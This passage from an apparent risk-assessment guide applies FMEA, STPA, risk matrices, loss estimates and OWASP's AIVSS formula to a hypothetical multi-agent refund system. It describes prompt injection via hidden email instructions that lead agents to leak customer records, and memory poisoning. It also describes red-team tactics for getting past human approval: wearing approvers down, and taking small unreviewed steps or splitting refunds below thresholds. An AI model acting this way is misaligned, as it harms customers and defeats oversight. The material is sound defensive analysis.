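Other industries have long used methods that don't assume an attacker. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers record how each part of a system could fail, why, what would follow, and how to detect and prevent the failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to data, models, tools, staff, adversaries and governance. The failures it covers include tools that time out, interfaces that change, unclear rules for escalating a problem, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

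Suppose the payment service sends a customer £80 but times out before confirming it. The Payer tries again and the customer receives £160 in total. Two payments with the same case number would be a sign of this failure, and a payment tool that refuses the second would prevent it. An assessor who thought only about attackers and hallucinations would probably miss this failure.

FMEA is less useful for failures that come from how the parts combine. For example, the Decider can split a large refund to stay below the approval threshold even though every part is doing its job.

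System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) handles such cases by treating safety as a control problem. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses under worst-case conditions. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers, with the commands they issue and the feedback they receive. In the refund system, the Decider sends payment commands to the Payer, the human approver can reject them, and delivery records and payment confirmations provide feedback.

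*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four situations in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are with examples from the refund system:

- The command is missing: a customer never receives a refund that the retailer owes.
- The command itself causes the hazard: the Payer sends a refund that is not due.
- The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the Payer sends £350 before the approver has answered.
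- The command lasts too long or stops too soon: a memory note about a temporary Christmas returns policy still applies in March.

The missing refund is a useful find. Attackers want the retailer to pay, so a list of attacks is unlikely to include a customer the agents wrongly turn away.

At this stage, the analyst ignores causes and existing safeguards. The analyst then works out how each unsafe command could come about. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists a "flawed process model" as one cause, meaning that the controller's picture of the situation is wrong. A hallucinated decision fits this description because the Decider issues a reasonable command for an order that does not exist.

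STPA takes time, and its results depend on the analyst's diagram. Even with a correct diagram of the refund system, an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection might not think of hidden text in an email. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that STPA has only recently been applied to frontier AI, and the published analyses focus more on loss of control over advanced systems than on office work. A sensible compromise for the retailer would be to start from ARC's draft register, apply STPA's four situations to payments, emails and memory notes, and then check the result against OWASP's list.

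### Four entries for the refund system

The table has one entry for each of the four kinds of failure in the assessment. It lists owners by job title instead of name and gives ARC's terms in brackets.

| | Data exfiltration | Unauthorised action | Hallucinated decision | Cascading failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A hidden instruction in a customer's email reaches the Decider through the Reader's summary (external manipulation; file and data management) | The payment tool accepts any amount without checking for an approval (tool malfunction; business transactions) | The Decider invents a second kettle on an order (agent failure; model) | The Reader misreads an email and saves a note that all late deliveries earn a full refund (agent failure; memory) |
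| Failure | The Decider fetches other customers' records and the Payer emails them to the attacker | The Payer sends £350 that nobody approved | The Decider refunds £90 for an item the customer never bought | The Decider follows the false note in later cases |
| Harm | Loss of privacy and possible fraud against customers (data) | Money the retailer may not recover (identity and access management) | A wrong payment and a false case record (misrepresentation) | Repeated overpayments until someone deletes the note (misrepresentation) |
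| Affected data or system | Up to 400,000 customer records | Payment key and company funds | Case record and company funds | Long-term memory and all later cases about late deliveries |
| Existing safeguard | The Reader cannot open customer records; nothing checks the Payer's emails | A written rule that a person approves refunds above £200 | None for a refund this small | Human approval above £200; nobody reviews the notes |
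| Owner | Customer data manager | Payments manager | Refunds manager | Lead engineer for the agents |

Filling in the safeguards exposes weak points before any testing. The approval rule in the second entry exists only in writing, so the payments manager's first job is to have the system enforce it. ARC's draft register suggests letting agents propose transactions while a separate controller executes them.

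The definition of memory poisoning affects which failures the memory entry covers. Bryan and colleagues define it as the work of a threat actor, which would exclude the Reader's honest mistake. ARC's definition covers false information that enters memory "intentionally or inadvertently", so it includes the note whether a fraudster planted it or the Reader misunderstood.

### Overlap between entries

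The exfiltration entry matches at least two risks in ARC's draft (prompt injection through malicious data and exposure of sensitive data through database access) as well as OWASP's goal hijack. To avoid counting one leak three times, the retailer should write one entry for each path from cause to harm and attach the other categories as labels. It can merge two entries that have the same cause, safeguards and owner, but should keep them separate if a different safeguard would stop each one.

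Entries can also depend on the same safeguard. Human approval appears in two of the four above, and both risks rise if the approver starts clicking "yes" without reading. Microsoft reports that getting past human approval was the failure its red team exploited most consistently. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, or reached a harmful result through small steps that did not seem to need review individually. The approval step therefore deserves its own entry, with the approver's fatigue as the cause.

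### Testing whether the list is complete

Several tests can show that a register is incomplete, though none can prove it complete. The simplest is a grid with a row for each element or capability of the system and a column for each failure mode. The refund system has seven component and design elements and at least four capabilities, so with three failure modes the grid has at least 33 cells. Each cell needs an entry or a reason for leaving it blank. Every item in the data inventory should also appear in at least one entry.

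A grid of single elements can still miss failures that arise between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) links common arrangements of agents to the failures most likely in each. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a test method in which researchers inject 15 types of fault. The faults include lost memory, a wrong value passed to a tool, blind trust in another agent's message, and messages that circulate endlessly. Most of these can occur without an attacker, and the retailer could check whether its register has a place for each one.

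An assessor can also check the list against past incidents. None of the four entries above would cover the exposure at Meta, in which an engineer acted on an agent's faulty advice, because in each of them the agents cause the harm directly. A similar failure at the retailer might be a staff member relying on a wrong summary from the Reader when answering a complaint.

Two teams can also write lists separately and compare them, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 24 risks and the other finds 20, with 16 on both lists. The estimated total is:

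24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together the teams have found 28 risks, which suggests that they have missed about two. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. If both teams start from OWASP's list, their entries will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low, so the retailer should give them different starting points and treat the result as a minimum.

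Open-ended testing can find failures that nobody thought to list. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents through impersonation, social engineering, attempts to exhaust resources and instructions planted in files and memory. This approach suits unknown risks because one example is enough to show that a weakness exists, though finding none in two weeks would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Microsoft's year of tests began with a detailed taxonomy and still turned up unanticipated failures.

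## Scoring likelihood and impact on a scale

A risk register can hold more entries than an organisation can fix at once, so the assessor has to rank them, usually with a risk matrix. In the five-by-five version, the assessor rates each entry's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings for a score between 1 and 25. The organisation decides which scores count as low, medium or high, and often colours the cells green, yellow and red.

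Two people can score the same risk quite differently unless the levels are clearly defined. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. One level of exposure covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more, so it is unclear where to place a situation that occurs eight times a year.

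### Defining the levels

Each likelihood level needs a number and a time period. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the five bands in Britain's National Risk Register. The lowest is below 0.2%, and the others start at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, so each boundary is five times the one before. This is a logarithmic scale, which can cover both very rare and very common events with only a few levels.

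The retailer could use steps of ten and a period of one month, since it already counts its cases by the month:

| Level | Likelihood in one month | Money lost per incident | Customers affected per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Under £1,000 | None |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | £1,000 to £10,000 | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | £10,000 to £100,000 | 10 to 999 |
| 4 | 10% or more, but less than one incident expected | £100,000 to £1 million | 1,000 to 99,999 |
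| 5 | One or more incidents expected | £1 million or more | 100,000 or more |

A value on a boundary goes into the higher level. The impact is the higher of the money and customer levels, minus one if the retailer can undo all the harm within a day. For example, £15,000 of wrong refunds would normally be level 3, but they would be level 2 if the bank had not yet sent them and could cancel them all.

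The assessor also has to decide which version of an event to score. A leak might expose one address or 400,000 records, but the matrix allows only one impact score. The National Risk Register uses a reasonable worst case. If the retailer does the same, the likelihood must also refer to that worst case, because combining the chance of any leak with the harm of the largest one would overstate the risk.

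### Singapore's risk factors

A new agent has no record of incidents, so assessors have to base its first scores on features of the system. IMDA's original framework, from January 2026, listed five factors that affect impact and three that affect likelihood. Version 1.5, published in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added two more likelihood factors. The table applies all ten to the refund system.

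| Factor | Affects | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Low, because the agents handle money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | 400,000 customer records |
| Access to external systems | Impact | The Payer sends money and emails out of the company |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Few tools, but one of them makes payments |
| Reversibility | Impact | Nobody can unsend an email, and a payment may be hard to recover |
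| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agents work in a fixed order but make most decisions alone |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | The agents must interpret free text and apply refund rules |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Anyone can email the Reader |
| Outside provider or operator (new in 1.5) | Likelihood | Depends on who supplies and runs the agents |
| System complexity (new in 1.5) | Likelihood | Three agents share a long-term memory |

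External access affects both likelihood and impact. Outgoing access raises the impact, because an agent that can reach other companies' systems can leak data to them or overload them with requests. Incoming access raises the likelihood, because outside content may carry a prompt injection. The assessor should therefore score outgoing and incoming access separately. For example, if the retailer made the Payer use a fixed email template, a successful attack would do less harm, but the template would not reduce the number of attackers who could write to the Reader.

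Version 1.5 also expands some of the original factors. Under sensitive data, IMDA now notes that the risk rises if an agent has persistent memory that can store the data across sessions, as the refund system does. Under reversibility, it warns that an action may be hard to undo if it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

IMDA calls its list non-exhaustive and gives the factors no weights or levels. An assessor can use them to justify a score but not to derive one, so two assessors could agree on all ten rows and still disagree about whether the likelihood of a leak is 3 or 4.

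### Other ways to score an agent

Tracing the steps an attack would require can make its likelihood score less arbitrary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for a model of a healthcare system in which an agent coordinates patient records, outside services and a language model. It uses an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it on the branches. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed.

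For the goal of interfering with medical procedures, they score four risks by multiplying likelihood and impact:

- misdiagnosis of a critical illness: 4 × 5 = 20
- corrupted medication advice: 4 × 4 = 16
- an unauthorised procedure: 3 × 4 = 12
- one patient's information affecting another's care: 3 × 3 = 9

Each likelihood score depends on how much medical knowledge and technical skill an attacker would need on the most feasible path. Prompt injection needs little of either, so it gets a 4. The unauthorised procedure gets a 3 because the attacker would usually also need a weakness in the software that routes tasks. The same reasoning applies to the worst leak in the refund system, where an attack has to get through the Reader, the Decider and the Payer.

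These likelihoods measure how hard an attack is, not how often it will happen. An easy attack may be rare if nobody gains from it. Scoring only the most feasible path also leaves out the others. Five independent paths, each with a 5% chance of success in a month, would give an attacker about a 23% chance of succeeding by at least one of them that month. On the retailer's scale, each path alone would be level 3, but the overall risk would be level 4. Nagaraja and Bahsi have not yet checked their method and results with healthcare and security experts.

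*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) uses autonomy in place of likelihood. Its four levels of autonomy run from a model that helps with a person's own work to one that acts without oversight, much like IMDA's levels of human involvement. It combines these with three levels of impact to sort uses into four risk classes. A tool that suggests improvements to engineering requirements has medium impact, but an engineer approves every change, so it is low risk. A system that tells non-lawyers whether a law applies to them is high risk, because its users cannot check the answer and a mistake could put them in breach of the law.

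This approach needs no data about failures, so it is useful for deciding early how much scrutiny a project needs. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD similarly uses five levels of agency to choose between a light review, an impact assessment and a fuller technical review. But autonomy is a poor substitute for likelihood when the assessor has to compare specific failures. An agent that makes a mistake in one case out of ten gets the same class as one that makes a mistake in one out of 10,000 if their autonomy and impact match. Otten and colleagues say that their framework still needs validation.

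A broader formula comes from Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

Here R is the risk. E is exposure, or how many users, documents, tools and channels can reach the system. F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact and D is the maturity of the defences. O is observability, or how well the organisation could reconstruct what happened after an incident. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not specify the function f, so nobody can calculate a score from the formula. Two companies could assign the same five values to each agent and still rank the agents in opposite orders if one gave more weight to impact and the other to defences. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, does specify how to calculate a score.

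The five letters still make a useful checklist, especially O, which the usual matrix leaves out. If the retailer's logs did not show which memory note influenced a refund, a false note could cause overpayments for longer.

### First scores for the refund system

The retailer can now score the four entries in its register. The likelihoods are guesses until the retailer has test results.

| Entry | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
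|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction leads the agents to email out customer records | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| A misread email leaves a false refund rule in memory | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The Decider invents a detail and pays for it | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The Payer sends money without the required approval | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The leak gets a 5 for impact because the Decider can open all 400,000 records. Its likelihood score of 3 means that a leak on that scale has a 1% to 10% chance of happening each month.

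Suppose 2,000 cases a month concern late deliveries and the false memory note adds £60 to each refund. If nobody noticed for a month, the retailer would overpay by £120,000, which is level 4.

If the Decider invents a detail in one case out of 500, it will do so 40 times a month, so the likelihood score is 5. A £90 refund scores only 1 for financial impact, but the error also puts a false record on a customer's file, which raises the impact score to 2.

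The register's example of an unauthorised payment was £350, but the payment tool accepts any amount, so a misplaced decimal point could turn that into £35,000. The larger amount is a more suitable worst case, and it gives an impact score of 3.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Suppose the retailer compares two other risks. One is a 9% chance in a month of losing £90,000, which scores 3 × 3 = 9. The other is an 11% chance of losing £11,000, which scores 4 × 3 = 12. The expected loss of each is its probability multiplied by the amount:

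0.09 × £90,000 = £8,100

0.11 × £11,000 = £1,210

The second risk gets the higher score, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of the first's. Its likelihood is only slightly higher but falls in the next level up, and the two amounts fall within the same level despite the large difference between them.

Multiplying likelihood by impact is also a problem because the levels are ranks, which show order but not the distance between levels. On the retailer's scale, each step up in likelihood means roughly ten times as many incidents, but a step from 1 to 2 doubles the score, while a step from 4 to 5 raises it by only a quarter.

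Adding the ranks would suit a scale with tenfold steps better than multiplying them, because powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents. Adding would not fix the example above, where the sums would be 6 and 7 and the smaller risk would still come first.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of the method, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, in which two fuel leaks are scored with a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, so the leak with the larger spills gets the higher rating. But the other leak releases 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, over five times as much.

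Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more frequent risks are the less severe ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a matrix that has only two levels on each side. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that:

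frequency = 0.75 − severity

The matrix rates a risk with a severity of 0.3 and a frequency of 0.45 as low because both values are low. The product is 0.135. It rates a risk with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 as medium because one value is high, but the product is only 0.065. Both risks lie on the line where severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and every medium risk on that line has a smaller product than every low one.

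Real risks often follow this pattern, because organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious failures. In the refund system, for example, the Decider often makes small errors, while a leak is much rarer but far more harmful.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the concern on data about 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a negative correlation of −0.81. The matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, although the largest risk rated low was 1,000 times the smallest. A ranking error appeared only after the researchers added four artificial data points based on the pattern in the real ones, so Cox's problem can arise with realistic figures.

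### The case for keeping the matrix

Supporters of the matrix value the discussion it prompts. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) argues that this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and produces results quickly. At the retailer, an engineer might give the leak a likelihood of 2 and a security specialist might give it a 4. They could compare their reasons without needing a precise probability, and might find that the engineer had pictured one attacker sending one email while the specialist had assumed hundreds of attempts.

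Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning the method. They recommend that its results inform decisions without driving them, and they admit that people may find it hard to use the matrix sceptically while they see it as a simple tool.

Readers can misunderstand a matrix even if its scores are sound. A leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which studies how to communicate risk, reports that members of the public got only 7 out of 18 comparisons right with a common design. The colours also biased them towards changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A manager might therefore pay for a small improvement that moves a risk from red to yellow rather than a larger one that leaves a risk red.

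In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, Sutherland and colleagues found that a risk matrix was not always clearer than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its labels increased at the same rate as the risks, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The participants were members of the public reading about floods, so professional assessors might do better.

The retailer can reasonably use the matrix to decide which entries to investigate first. It should keep the likelihood and impact beside every score, because a 5 can mean either a trivial error that happens every month or a very unlikely catastrophe. It should also record the estimates behind the ranks, since nobody can recover a 9% chance or a £90,000 loss from "3 × 3". It needs those estimates for spending decisions, because Cox shows that an organisation cannot work out from the categories alone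 how best to divide its money between safeguards.

### Frequencies and loss ranges

Krisper would replace the matrix with actual quantities. The table gives an invented estimate for each of the retailer's four entries, within the levels the retailer has already chosen.

| Entry | Frequency | Loss per incident | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer records | 2% chance a month | £2 million | £40,000 |
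| False rule in memory | 5% chance a month | £120,000 | £6,000 |
| Invented details | 40 a month | £90 | £3,600 |
| Unauthorised payment | 3% chance a month | £35,000 | £1,050 |

The order is the same as in the matrix, but the gaps are very different. The leak scored 15 and the unauthorised payment 9, yet the expected loss from the leak is 38 times that from the payment. Expected losses, unlike ranks, can also be added up. They total £50,650 a month, with 79% coming from the leak.

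An average can mislead as well, because rare large losses dominate it. If the first, second and fourth risks are independent, none of them will happen in about 90% of months, and the retailer will lose only the £3,600 from invented details. A manager who watched the system for half a year might well conclude that it was cheap to run. The chance of a much worse month is:

| Loss in one month | Chance of exceeding it |
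|---|---|
| £10,000 | 9.7% |
| £100,000 | 6.9% |
| £1 million | 2.0% |

A graph of these figures is called a loss exceedance curve. The retailer can compare the curve with the losses it is willing to accept. If the directors will accept at most a 1% chance of losing over £1 million in a month, the leak alone exceeds that limit, so fixing the other three problems would not be enough. Over a year, the chance of at least one such leak is about 21%.

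The retailer can also calculate a tail loss, the average loss in the worst months. For the worst 5% of months, this is about £880,000, or 17 times the overall average. Two systems with the same expected loss can have very different tail losses, and a company with little cash may reasonably prefer frequent small errors to rare large ones.

Single figures like these suggest more certainty than anyone has before deployment. Krisper recommends estimating ranges and combining them through Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a frequency and a loss at random from their ranges, calculates the total loss for one simulated month and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated months with losses above a given amount is an estimate of the chance of exceeding that amount in a real month.

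The simulation shows how much the expected loss depends on each guess, though it cannot make a bad guess better. If the monthly chance of a £2 million leak could be between 0.5% and 8%, the expected loss could be between £10,000 and £160,000 a month. Any plausible error in the estimate for unauthorised payments would change the expected loss far less, so the retailer should test for leaks first. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods, like the matrix, cannot account for something the assessor has left out.

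Some harm also has no natural price. The £2 million might cover legal costs, compensation and lost business, but it would not measure the harm to customers. The retailer should therefore report the number of people exposed separately, and not as an average. A 2% monthly chance of exposing 400,000 people averages 8,000 people a month, but the actual number in any month would be close to either zero or 400,000.

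## Scoring agent vulnerabilities with the AIVSS formula

Security teams have a standard way to rate software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom and reach the agent has. Both systems rate vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, while the retailer's matrix rates whole events. One vulnerability in the refund system is that the Decider may follow instructions hidden in a customer's email.

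### What a CVSS score measures

The current standard is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. To get a base score between 0 and 10, the assessor answers 11 questions. Five concern how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, whether the attacker must get around a security measure, whether the attack needs particular conditions, what access rights it needs, and whether another person has to take part. The other six concern the harm, with three covering the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and three covering the same properties in "subsequent systems", meaning any others the attack goes on to affect.

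Subsequent systems matter a great deal for agents because an agent's tools connect it to other systems. OWASP advises assessors to count everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The boundary between the vulnerable system and subsequent systems can be hard to draw. FIRST treats a database that serves only one product as part of that product, so a database used only by the refund agents would belong to the vulnerable system. If the retailer's website also uses the customer records, they are a subsequent system, and the score may change.

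The numbers come from expert judgement. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare them, and used the comparisons to rank the groups. A calculator looks up the right group and adjusts the score slightly for the exact answers. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

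A base score measures severity, not risk. Scorers assume a reasonable worst case and an attacker who knows the system well, and they do not estimate how often attacks will happen. The score, as FIRST defines it, also excludes the number of customers affected and the money lost. Stealing every record in a database could therefore get the same score whether it covers 4,000 customers or 400,000.

### The ten factors

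*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The project had planned to follow version 0.5 with version 1.0, so the formula may well change again. An assessor should check for a newer release and record the version used for each score.

AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent multiplies the harm of an ordinary flaw. OWASP gives the example of a SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret what it found and email the results to a competitor.

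The assessor scores each of ten factors 0 if the agent lacks it, 0.5 if it is present but limited, and 1 if it is unconstrained. OWASP chose only three levels to make the scores easier to repeat. The table applies the factors to the refund system.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | In the refund system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | Pays 90% of refunds without review | 1 |
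| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | Can open every customer record and pay any amount | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives plans and tool use | The Reader's written summary steers the Decider | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | Uses the email and records for one case | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak limits | Nothing checks the Payer's emails | 1 |
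| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Logs show its actions but only some of its reasoning | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | Has a long-term memory | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | Uses fixed accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex networks or swarms | Three known agents in a fixed order | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools, control flow or code | Cannot change itself | 0 |

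The total is 6.5. Another flaw in the same system could get a different total, because OWASP's examples score each factor by how much it matters to the attack. In an example about a compromised software library, the language factor gets a 0 because the attack works entirely through code. Under OWASP's definitions, however, the scores depend only on what the agent can do. An assessor has to choose one reading and use it consistently.

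### The calculation

AIVSS first works out the uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and then the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the room left between the CVSS score and 10. The factors determine how much of that room the agent fills.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP scores a published exploit almost as high as an active attack because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and need no technical preparation, and because AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

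The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1, since safeguards for agents are often incomplete or untested. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and applies the same severity bands as CVSS.

In OWASP's example of a cascading failure, an attacker sends a message through a customer-facing agent that throws the agents behind it into error. The CVSS score is 7.1 and the factor sum is 8.0:

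AARS = (10 − 7.1) × 0.80 × 0.97 = 2.25

AIVSS = (7.1 + 2.25) × 1 = 9.35, which rounds to 9.4

The uplift moves the flaw from High to Critical. The effect is larger in the goal manipulation example, where an attacker gradually shifts the aims of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. Here the CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5:

AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

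AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

This flaw's severity rises from Low to High. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the underlying flaw.

Both examples depart from FIRST's definitions. OWASP rates the cascade as a complex attack because the attacker must know the agents' internal logic, but FIRST doesn't count such knowledge towards complexity. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP counts the attacker's own conversation as user interaction, although FIRST counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting either error would raise the CVSS score.

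For the refund system, suppose the hidden-instruction flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7. With a factor sum of 6.5, the uplift is 0.82 and the final score is 9.5, so the flaw is Critical.

### Why OWASP replaced the average

In version 0.5, OWASP used a different formula:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

The old formula used a plain average because it is easy to understand and treats the flaw and the agent around it as equally important. It scored the cascade at 7.1, from a factor sum of 7.5, and goal manipulation at 3.0, from a factor sum of 4.0. With version 0.8's factor sums, it would give 7.3 and 4.2. So most of the rise in goal manipulation's score, from 3.0 to 7.1, comes from the new formula, and the rest comes from higher factor scores.

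The average had a serious defect. It could make a severe flaw look mild if the agent was simple, even though the harm was no smaller. In the compromised library example, an attacker takes over the whole computer as soon as the agent starts, which scores 9.3 under CVSS. Version 0.5 gave the agent a factor sum of only 1.0, because its special abilities added little to the attack, and the average came to 5.0, or Medium.

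The new formula fixes this by adding to the CVSS score, and it would give 9.4 with the old factor sum of 1.0. But OWASP also raised the factor sum for the same scenario to 6.5, which took the published score to 9.7. Language replaced planning as one of the ten factors between versions, but both scored 0 in this example, so the whole increase in the factor sum comes from new judgements about the other nine.

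The table compares the published scores. OWASP also revised the CVSS score for orchestration, which was 8.3 in version 0.5.

| OWASP's example | CVSS in v0.8 | Factor sum in v0.8 | AIVSS v0.8 | AIVSS v0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
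| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

### Nearly everything comes out High or Critical

AIVSS version 0.8 rates seven of the ten examples Critical and the other three High, while version 0.5 rated none of them Critical. CVSS alone rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. A team that fixes its Critical flaws first would therefore get less help from the version 0.8 scores than from the CVSS scores.

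OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the order of findings and recommends that teams prioritise by AIVSS instead of CVSS. In its own examples, however, only one pair changes places, with cascading failures (9.4) overtaking identity impersonation (9.3). Both are Critical, so OWASP's advice is to treat them as equally urgent.

Rearranging the formula shows why the scores bunch together. For a factor sum of 6.5, the default threat multiplier and no mitigation, it becomes:

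AIVSS = 6.3 + 0.37 × CVSS

The agent's design contributes 6.3 points whatever the flaw, and each CVSS point adds only 0.37. In the refund system, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more would be High, and any with 7.2 or more would be Critical. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which FIRST labels "None", would not normally go in a register, but it would still get 6.3. A partial fix that greatly reduced a flaw's CVSS score would lower its AIVSS score by much less.

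The factors affect the score most when a flaw has a low CVSS score. Changing one factor by 0.5 changes the goal manipulation score by 0.38, but changes the score of a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 by only 0.03. If goal manipulation had a factor sum of 6.0 instead of 6.5, its score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7 and its rating from High to Medium.

An assessor could easily make that change. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goal. But under the definition, agents get a full point only if they can alter their tools, control flow or code, and half a point if they can change only their own instructions or settings. Half a point seems closer to the definition, and it would make the flaw Medium.

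### The effect of claiming a safeguard

The mitigation factor can matter more than the ten agent factors combined. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, the agent factors can add at most 0.6, whereas partial mitigation takes off at least 1.6. Partial mitigation caps any flaw's score at 8.3, which is below Critical, and strong mitigation caps it at 6.7, which is below High.

OWASP counts mitigation as strong only if the safeguards are effective, tested and enforceable under real conditions. Even then, the factor goes no lower than 0.67 because agents behave unpredictably and, in OWASP's view, no safeguard can remove all the added risk. OWASP calls the figure provisional and intends to revise it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

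A single multiplier still treats very different safeguards alike. It reduces the tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. Goal manipulation, the milder flaw, falls only to 4.7, which is still more than twice its CVSS score.

CVSS accounts for safeguards more specifically. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the assessor changes the value of the metric that a safeguard affects. For example, a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit scores 9.3. If a firewall limits the attack to a nearby network, the score falls to 8.7. If the organisation also has an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack, the score falls to 7.7. The assessor has to identify which part of the attack each safeguard makes harder, and FIRST recommends testing the safeguard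 before adjusting the score.

Using both methods risks counting a safeguard more than once. Suppose the retailer limits the Decider to the one customer record linked to each case, which lowers the flaw's CVSS score from 8.7 to 6.9 and its AIVSS score from 9.5 to 8.9. If the retailer also lowers the tools factor to 0.5 for the same limit, the AIVSS score falls to 8.7. If it then claims the limit as strong mitigation too, the score falls to 5.8, and the flaw moves from Critical to Medium because one change was counted three times.

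The first two adjustments are reasonable because the change reduces both the possible harm and the agent's access. The retailer should apply the mitigation factor only to safeguards it has not already counted, such as a separate check on outgoing emails.

### Equal weights and ordinal scores

Every factor has the same weight. If the retailer required human approval for every refund, the autonomy factor could fall from 1 to 0. Removing the agents' long-term memory could also cut persistence from 1 to 0, and the score would drop by the same amount. But for a flaw that lets an attacker trigger false payments, requiring approval would probably help far more than removing memory.

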